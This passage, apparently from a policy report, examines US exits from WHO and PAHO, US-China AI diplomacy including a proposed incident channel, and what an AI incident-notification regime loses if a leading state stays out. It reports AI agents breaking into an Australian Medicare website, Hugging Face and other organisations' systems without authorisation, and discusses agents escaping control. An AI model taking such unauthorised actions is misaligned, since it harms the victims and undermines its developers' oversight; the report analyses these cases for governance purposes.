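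This link is weakening too. The president's 2027 budget request would end American funding for PAHO, which it calls "corrupt" along with WHO. The United States is responsible for half of members' dues and had built up nearly $135 million in unpaid dues since 2024, according to *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026). PAHO has cut its budget by 17% and expects to reduce its posts from 1,042 to about 869.

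Congress could still fund the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). More than 100 former officials from both parties have asked it to, including former health secretaries and Army surgeons general. Andrew Natsios, a Republican who supports PAHO and held humanitarian posts under several presidents, called it "delusional to think we can stop disease at our borders". Washington does not dispute that the United States is a PAHO member, but for now it does not pay.

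### States that joined on their own

Some American states and New York City have turned to WHO directly for outbreak information. On 23 January 2026, the day after the federal government declared the exit complete, California announced that it was joining the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, a WHO network of more than 360 public-health institutions, laboratories and universities. Illinois, New York State and New York City followed by 10 February. Members meet every week, exchange reports on outbreaks and sometimes send experts abroad. New York City's health department said it wanted direct access to this information before crowds arrived for that summer's football World Cup.

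Membership probably replaces some of what these places might otherwise have lost. California and New York have large health departments and busy international airports, and a weekly call with foreign colleagues is useful to both. The network also gives WHO contacts inside the United States that don't depend on the White House.

But the network is voluntary and separate from the legal duty to notify. American states are not parties to the health regulations and have no focal point that can send WHO an official notice. When a Nebraska laboratory finds an unusual flu virus, the state tells CDC, and the federal government decides whether and when to tell WHO. Other countries therefore still depend on the federal government to warn them about an outbreak in California, even though California's officials may now hear sooner about one in Africa.

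## Which international AI arrangements have the United States and China accepted or refused?

Since 2025 the United States has opposed governing AI through international bodies, while China wants the United Nations to take the lead. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. They have published almost nothing about how it would work, and by early December 2026 neither appears to have announced that it was open.

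| Date | Arrangement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Joined | Joined |
| February 2025 | Declaration of the Paris AI summit | Declined to sign | Signed |
| September 2025 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Opposed | Supported |
| September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries | Signed | Not a party |
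| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Agreed | Agreed, by the American account |

### The American refusals

American opposition to international AI bodies is recent. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Biden administration then backed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI.

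The second Trump administration abandoned this approach in steps. In February 2025 it declined to sign the nonbinding Paris declaration but did not yet reject global governance outright. That August the United States did not force a vote, and the UN General Assembly approved two new bodies by consensus. One is a scientific panel on AI, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. The other is the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss safety, gaps between rich and poor countries, and how national rules fit together.

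The United States openly broke with other countries over AI governance on 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue's launch. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS understood him to be sceptical even of voluntary compacts. No other country took this position. American officials did not attend the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

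Kratsios repeated the message at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He instead offered other countries American technology, with new financing to help them buy it and volunteers to help them use it. He also announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. So Washington does want common AI standards, as long as it leads the work on them.

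The Global Dialogue's first annual meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026. The US position had not softened by September, when Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

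### How similar is this to the case against WHO?

American officials have used much the same language about AI as about WHO. Congressman Tom Tiffany complained of "unelected globalists" in health policy, and Kratsios complained of a "globalist scheme". Kennedy and Rubio accused WHO of being too open to Chinese influence. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan made the same complaint about international AI bodies and listed countering Chinese influence in them as a goal. It also criticised "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", much as American diplomats later objected to "divisive ideologies" in the UN's pandemic declaration.

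But in the health dispute, the administration was objecting to an organisation with a budget and binding regulations. The Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so a disclaimer like the one in the Pandemic Agreement would add little, and careful drafting is unlikely to persuade Washington.

The administration also has a commercial reason to oppose AI rules, which it did not have in the WHO dispute. It wants American technology to become the world's standard through exports, and if it believes it is ahead, it has little reason to let competitors help write the rules. CSIS reports that the administration sees international governance as an obstacle to innovation and to the spread of American technology.

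The administration seems to have changed its mind about how dangerous AI is. In his 2025 speech, Kratsios called existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation". A year later, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Different officials may hold different views, but the government as a whole now accepts that some AI risks warrant talks with a rival, while still opposing global governance.

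### China's case for the United Nations

At the same Security Council debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for AI norms and standards based on international consensus. China warned that AI governance could otherwise become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". It had taken a similar position at Bletchley and Paris, so its support for international bodies is not just a reaction to the American withdrawal.

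China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released three days after the American plan in July 2025, treats the United Nations as the main place for governing AI. The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

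This policy serves Chinese interests. Ma used his speech to attack "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American controls on chip exports. Rules made by consensus would also reduce the influence of the United States, which has the strongest AI companies. CSIS therefore sees China's position partly as an attempt to weaken American leadership and win goodwill. These motives don't make the proposals bad, but they make China's support for the United Nations weak evidence of how openly it would report its own incidents. Chinese officials replied late when WHO asked about Wuhan, even though China had accepted the International Health Regulations long before COVID-19.

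Chinese officials are meanwhile preparing for AI emergencies at home. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of its risks and responding to emergencies. The national emergency plan, revised earlier that year, also covers AI security. The firmest duties come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four.

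Those rules would probably apply if hackers broke into a Chinese AI company. They fit less well if a model behaves dangerously without damaging a network or leaking data. In either case the company reports to Chinese authorities, and the rules do not require Beijing to warn anyone abroad.

### How the incident channel came about

American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Under Trump, talks followed from his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. That July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race.

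On Sunday 20 September, alongside trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving out chips was probably sensible, because they are the main AI dispute between the two countries and China could have made any warning system conditional on getting more of them.

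Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view on major risks, such as AI agents escaping control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The Chinese side was less specific, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. A few hours after the summit ended, the White House published a fact sheet that included an AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written before the fact sheet came out, says the summit ended without one.

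### What the two governments published

The United States and China established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to take place by November 2026. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The whole agreement, as published, is three sentences long. The American version is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage.

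SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not limit the channel to systems smarter than people.

China's version of the agreement is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It matches the American text almost word for word, so the two sides evidently negotiated the wording. However, the Chinese text puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November, and it uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same agreement differently within a day of making it. That could be a problem if they later have to decide what counts as an "incident".

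The dialogue is a series of meetings about AI in general, while the channel is for warnings when something has gone wrong. In September the governments established the dialogue, which had already met once, but only agreed to establish the channel.

The United States and China also promised to improve communication between their armed forces. They agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. Neither government has explained which line officials should use if an incident involves a military AI system. A delay of a few hours while officials work out whom to call could matter a great deal.

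### What is missing

Officials would find little guidance in the published texts on how to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. Comparison with the health regulations shows that the two governments still have much to settle, or at least to publish.

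| | International Health Regulations | US-China channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | Yes to two of four questions, or a listed disease | "Incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | None |
| Who sends it | A named national focal point | Not stated |
| Who receives it | WHO, which can tell other states | The other government |
| Can the receiver demand an answer? | Yes, WHO can ask for verification | Not stated |
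| What follows an alert | Help, warnings to others, possibly an emergency declaration | Not stated |
| Legal force | Binding regulations | A summit understanding |

The two governments may have agreed on more in private. Some secrecy would make sense, since a published list of triggers could show hackers or other states what each side fears most. But even a confidential arrangement needs someone to receive notifications, and publishing the name of the office responsible would reveal little.

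Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese commentary account with links to state media, gave an unusually detailed list of what remained to be done. People on the Chinese side of the talks told the account that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account wanted the governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, and then to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also wanted consequences if either side failed to report.

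This commentary is not official policy, so it shows only that some people close to the Chinese government want a firmer arrangement. But it describes something close to an AI notification regime, and it goes further than the health regulations on penalties. It also calls for more countries to have a say, which Washington would be most likely to object to.

It also reported a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first and build trust. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, but a state cannot speak for the United States in an AI emergency, just as it cannot send WHO an official outbreak notice.

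### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' fuller reprint, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he wanted the dialogue partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

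Bessent's remarks clarify the channel's purpose a little. The White House had written only of "communication", which could mean answering questions after the event rather than alerting the other government unprompted. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would allow warnings but not necessarily require them, and a week after his speech it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

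### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there appears to be no public account of a separate session of the AI dialogue.

Whether the promised exchange happened depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent also linked the two. If so, it took place on time. If the exchange was meant to be a meeting of officials to work out the details, as the Chinese commentary suggested, nothing published shows that they met. On 24 November, five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for that month.

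The leaders' own discussion seems to have been general. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control.

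The most specific result, which Bessent announced on 20 November, was an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). Biden and Xi had reached a much narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). It does not require either side to warn the other about anything.

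The two governments continued to compete. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry that day about an AI supply-chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries, spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The summit still went ahead, so at least one new round of chip controls has not ended the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

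### What Washington asks of AI developers at home

The American government can warn China only about AI incidents it knows of, and it depends largely on AI companies to report them. In 2026 it made two formally voluntary arrangements with those companies.

The first, an executive order from June, calls for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice, however, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing.

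The second is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, days after Xi's visit. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

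Neither arrangement appears to send information abroad. The order gives the American government access, and the accord's published deadlines concern teams, auditors and controls inside the companies. Both could still help an alert system indirectly. Officials who have tested a model before its release would understand a later incident faster, and an auditor might notice a problem that a company had missed or played down.

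But the United States has not said that it would share what it learns this way. It has been secretive about the framework even at home. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding details in early November. Given this secrecy, foreign governments cannot count on receiving test results.

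### Why refuse a UN forum and accept a line to Beijing?

The United States would rather exchange AI warnings with China, its main rival, than discuss AI at the United Nations, and the administration sees no contradiction in this. When Kratsios rejected global governance, he wrote in the same statement that the United States was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue" on AI.

One explanation is that a channel between two governments leaves Washington in control. No Director-General can declare an emergency, and no majority can adopt a rule. Washington decides what to send and can stop at any time. If this is why it agreed, the gaps in the September texts may be part of the appeal, and the duties and penalties called for in the Chinese commentary could make the channel harder for Washington to accept.

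China is also the country with which mistaking a malfunction for an attack would be most dangerous. A message from the other capital could help prevent that mistake, even if officials did not fully trust it. Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which both governments found useful even though they were adversaries.

The United States does accept some agreements with several countries at once, such as its supply-chain pact with nine others. It objects to bodies in which nearly every country has a say and which might one day make rules for American companies. Its health policy has followed a similar pattern since it announced its exit from WHO, with separate agreements replacing a common organisation.

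The United States has so far only promised to build a channel, while its refusals are already policy. The main test will be whether either government uses the channel to report an embarrassing incident. Even if the channel works well, it would warn only two countries, because neither text requires the United States or China to pass an alert on to anyone else. China accepted that limit despite its demand that every country be able to take part.

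## What would an AI notification regime lose if a leading AI state left or stayed out?

If the United States or China left an AI notification regime or never joined it, the regime would probably miss many of the most important warnings. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A notification regime depends on the states where incidents begin.
2. Only a few states have advanced AI.
3. Those states may leave or refuse to join.
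4. Other states cannot replace the missing reports.

The first two premises are mostly right. The third fits the United States better than China, and the fourth holds for only some kinds of incident. The argument also assumes that members report and non-members stay silent, but WHO's experience supports neither assumption.

### How much one exit could cost

The loss of coverage when a state leaves depends on how many incidents begin there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every state belongs to the regime and reports 80% of the serious incidents that begin on its territory, so the regime covers 80% of all incidents. If 5% of incidents begin in a state that leaves and stops reporting, the others still report 80% of the remaining 95%, and coverage falls to 76%. If 70% begin there, the others report 80% of the remaining 30%, and coverage falls to 24%.

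Outsiders may find out about some of that state's incidents anyway. If they detect a quarter of them, coverage rises by 17.5 points to 41.5%, about half of what it was before the exit. In general, coverage after the exit is *r*(1 − *s*) + *ds*, where *s* is the departing state's share of incidents, *r* is the rate at which the other states report, and *d* is the share of the departing state's incidents that outsiders detect.

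The example counts every incident equally, which may understate the loss, since the most capable models can presumably do the most damage. The 70% figure is only illustrative. Nobody has a good count of where serious AI incidents begin, partly because an incident can begin in two places at once.

### Where does an AI incident begin?

The doctors who treat the first patients in an outbreak usually work in the country that has to send the alert. With AI, the developer may be in one country and the damage in another, as happened to Australia in 2026.

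In June of that year, OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

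| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
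| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies hear of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The last two dates come from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report. In it, Albanese dates the breach to 18 July, which is probably a mistake, because OpenAI and the tabled documents both date it to June.

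The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about three months after it happened. For up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew about it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before Australia did, and Australian officials took another nine days to pass the warning up.

A 24-hour rule like the one in the health regulations could have cut about four weeks from the thirteen-week delay, because the 24 hours would have started when someone assessed the incident, in August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days. The last nine days were a domestic problem that Australia could have fixed without US help, for instance by naming an office to receive such messages.

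It is also unclear whether this incident would have warranted an international alert. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government said the agent had not reached any personal data. The breach was too small to meet Karson and Koh's definition of an incident. But an agent that breaks into a foreign government's computers without being asked has arguably escaped its developer's control, which Gomez and Ball's team proposed as a trigger for immediate escalation.

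The case is better evidence about who can see an incident. Australia had the server that the agent attacked, and OpenAI had the records of what the agent did. Either could have raised the alarm, but only OpenAI did. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a rule for escalating incidents is useless if nobody holds the data needed to apply it. A developer may never see the harm its model does, while the government of the country where the harm occurs may see the damage without knowing that an AI system caused it.

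A notification regime depends on reports from both the developer's side and the victim's side of an incident. But a warning that arrives before any harm will usually have to come from the developer's side.

### Who has advanced AI?

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) places most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities in the United States and China.

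The United States has a large lead in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but one reason for the gap, that Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, applies to China as a whole.

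The lead in models is much smaller. In mid-November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked two American models highest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

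The second premise therefore holds for developers, but less well for incidents, because people use these models everywhere. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi's weights and run the model privately. If a criminal in Brazil did so, any resulting incident would begin in Brazil, and the Chinese developer would probably have no record of it. In such a case, a regime would lose little from China's absence but a lot from Brazil's.

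Closed models are different because people normally use them through the developer or its partners, who can keep records of what the models do. The best closed models are American, so on present evidence a regime would lose more warnings without the United States than without China. It would still badly need China to report thefts of model weights and failures inside Chinese companies.

### Do leading states walk out?

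States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. About 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that left eventually returned.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that exit is usually a bargaining move by a state that has failed to get its way from inside. A state is more likely to leave if its preferences have diverged from those of other members or if its power is declining, since a declining state will have less to bargain with later. Nationalism does not predict exit in their data, and neither does an organisation's power to enforce its rules. Other researchers have found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, so the finding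 on enforcement is still in dispute. If von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are right, an AI regime without enforcement powers would not necessarily keep its members any longer than one that had them.

This pattern only partly fits the United States on AI. No other country sided with it when it rejected global governance of AI at the UN in 2025, so its preferences are clearly unusual. But its power in AI is not obviously declining.

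The American record is also much less steady than one would expect from these averages. Under Ronald Reagan, the United States began its exit from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in 1983. It returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. Its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that reforms at UNESCO helped bring the country back both times, and that in 2023 it also wanted to keep China from gaining influence in its absence. The United States might one day join an AI regime out of a similar worry, if China had already joined.

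The Paris Agreement on climate change followed the same pattern, but faster. The United States accepted it in September 2016, and President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. The agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden reversed it on his first day as president, and the United States was a party again by 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term.

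A gap of 107 days matters little to a climate agreement whose targets run for years, but in an alert system, the most important message of the decade could fall within that gap. The fact that most states eventually return is therefore less reassuring for AI than for most other subjects.

In January 2026 the administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country belongs. It is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that it is leaving smaller bodies in which it has less influence and whose work the administration does not support. An AI regime that gave the United States one vote among 190 would be more like those bodies than like the UN or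 the World Bank.

A state may also win concessions just by threatening to leave. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for American mail and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. A leading AI state could use the same tactic to get a higher threshold for alerts or an exemption for its armed forces. The regime would then receive fewer reports, even if the state stayed.

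The penalties for leaving are probably too small to deter the United States. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that a state that withdraws looks riskier to investors and that other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, but that its material losses are limited on average. The state also becomes less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, but this doesn't affect the United States, which has a permanent seat.

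The right to leave also has advantages. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that governments commit more readily if they know they can get out. A leading AI state might never join a regime that it couldn't leave.

All this research concerns states that joined something and then left. The United States is more likely never to join, since it already opposes the UN's AI bodies even though they cannot bind anyone. China supports those bodies and has shown no sign of wanting to leave them. The greater risk with China is that it would join and then report late, as it did with COVID-19. The third premise is therefore well supported for the United States but does not cover the main problem with China.

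### Surviving without the leader

An organisation can survive a major exit and still fail at its job. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations since 1909 and found that withdrawals do not, on average, make an organisation more likely to die. A founding member's exit does raise the risk, but an economically powerful state's exit is associated with survival, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns.

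Their test of survival is lenient because it has to allow comparison across a century. An organisation counts as dead if it has fewer than three members, holds no full meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat. An AI notification regime without the United States and China could easily pass this test, since it could still have nearly 190 members and a yearly conference, but it could receive hardly any reports about the most capable models.

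When a state leaves or stays out, the remaining members tend to agree with each other more, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that America's absence may have helped the others finish the Pandemic Agreement. That is plausible for a treaty about sharing vaccines, but greater agreement helps much less with alerts, because the remaining members would still lack information that only the missing state has.

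Other states may also leave after a powerful one does. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries withdrew within five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Such a series of exits is unusual, and the countries may have shared a complaint rather than followed the United Kingdom. If a few states with small AI industries left an AI regime, coverage would barely shrink, but the regime would lose their dues and experts.

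### What can outsiders find by themselves?

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because outsiders' success at detecting incidents varies so much with the kind of incident. Outsiders do best when an incident leaves public traces. Gomez, Harré and colleagues cite an estimate by the group AI Forensics that the chatbot Grok, at its peak, produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour. Outsiders didn't need a report from the developer's government to discover this.

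A victim with good security can also notice an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which made the attack public five days before OpenAI confirmed its part, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI then began the review that uncovered the Australian breach, so Hugging Face's alertness indirectly led to the warning about that breach.

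Australia was less alert, although it is a rich country with a national cybersecurity office and an AI safety institute. An official inquiry will examine why its security agencies did not detect the break-in themselves. Many countries would probably do no better. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries share information about risks with each other.

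A government can also detect an incident without understanding it. Services Australia had confirmed the weakness in its website by 15 September, but the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials a week later. An outside investigator can find a weakness in a server but may need the developer's records to learn why the agent used it and whether the same agent attacked anyone else.

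Foreign governments have nothing to inspect if thieves copy a model's weights and keep quiet, or if an agent evades its controls inside a company's own network. These are among the incidents for which early warning would be most valuable. The example assumes that outsiders detect a quarter of the missing state's incidents, which may therefore be reasonable for incidents in general but too high for the ones that matter most.

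The remaining members could improve their chances of spotting an emergency by working together. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Costa Rica suggested that willing countries agree by 2027 on a minimum set of compatible arrangements. Chatham House says these could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that different national systems can read, and that countries could build them despite tension between the great powers. If five governments each saw one unusual break-in, they might recognise from reports in a shared format that the same model was responsible. They would still not learn of a sixth incident that only the developer had seen.

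### A silent member and a talkative outsider

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a state can belong to a regime and still conceal its incidents.

The other members lose less when a state leaves if it reported little as a member. In the earlier example, if the state where 70% of incidents begin stays in but reports only 30% of them, coverage is 45%, far below the 80% that the regime would have with an honest member. If the state then leaves and stops reporting, coverage falls by 21 points, to 24%. The same exit by an honest member would lower coverage by 56 points.

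A government can leave other countries uninformed without meaning to, because it cannot report what its companies have not told it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. California's law also requires harm in most cases, and some of its thresholds are very high: more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Under rules like these, a regulator may never learn of a break-in that hurts nobody, so even an honest American government could send other countries few warnings about such incidents.

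A state that leaves may also keep reporting. The United States has continued to send WHO outbreak notices since it declared its exit, and it shared information during the hantavirus outbreak of May 2026. If the leading AI state left but still reported 40% of its incidents, coverage would be 52%, compared with 45% if it stayed and reported only 30%.

This objection is right that reports matter more than formal membership. But the WHO comparison probably makes exit look too harmless. When the United States left, American and foreign health officials had been exchanging notices under the 2005 regulations for almost two decades, and those regulations probably still bind the country. The officials already had the contacts, the forms and the habit. A state that never joined an AI regime would have none of these, and no earlier commitment to keep. The notices the United States has sent since leaving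 have also been easy ones to send, and it would be harder to report an AI company's worst failure.

A state's membership also gives the other members a right to ask it questions. An AI regime could let its central body ask a government about a rumoured incident and expect a quick reply, as WHO can. A member that wanted to hide the incident would have to lie or break the rules by not answering, and either would carry some risk if the truth came out. A non-member could decline to answer without breaking any rule.

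### Could companies warn other countries themselves?

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach directly. Australian agencies had not noticed it, so the company could probably have kept quiet for longer. This is evidence that a regime might get some warnings from developers even if their government stayed out. In September, OpenAI also announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unauthorised actions by its models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

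The same case shows why a government might not want to rely on this. OpenAI said it waited from mid-August to 10 September because it wanted to give Australia a full account, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The health regulations address this temptation by requiring a notice before anyone knows the cause, whereas a company is free to wait.

A company also decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents at four Australian bodies. OpenAI considered the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure, since the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may well have been fair, but OpenAI was judging an incident on someone else's website. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised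 the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but did not name them. The public learned of the problem, but other governments could not tell from the announcement whether it had happened in their countries.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent. Albanese said the Australian inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. A developer that expects criminal charges after reporting an incident has some of the same incentives as a country that expects travel bans after reporting an outbreak. A company may also be unable to report an incident if it involves a military customer or if the company's own government orders it to keep quiet.

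Voluntary disclosure by companies would replace some of the reports a missing state would have made, mainly those about accidents that a company already understands and can admit without much harm to itself. It would be least reliable in the first days of a serious incident, when other countries most need to hear about it.

### What a leading state would want to hear

Besides supplying warnings, the leading AI states need them from others, which gives them a reason to join some kind of notification arrangement. The United States would want to know at once if a Chinese company lost control of a powerful model, and China would want the same warning about an American one. Their agreement in September 2026 to set up an incident channel suggests that both governments recognize this need, even though the United States rejects wider schemes.

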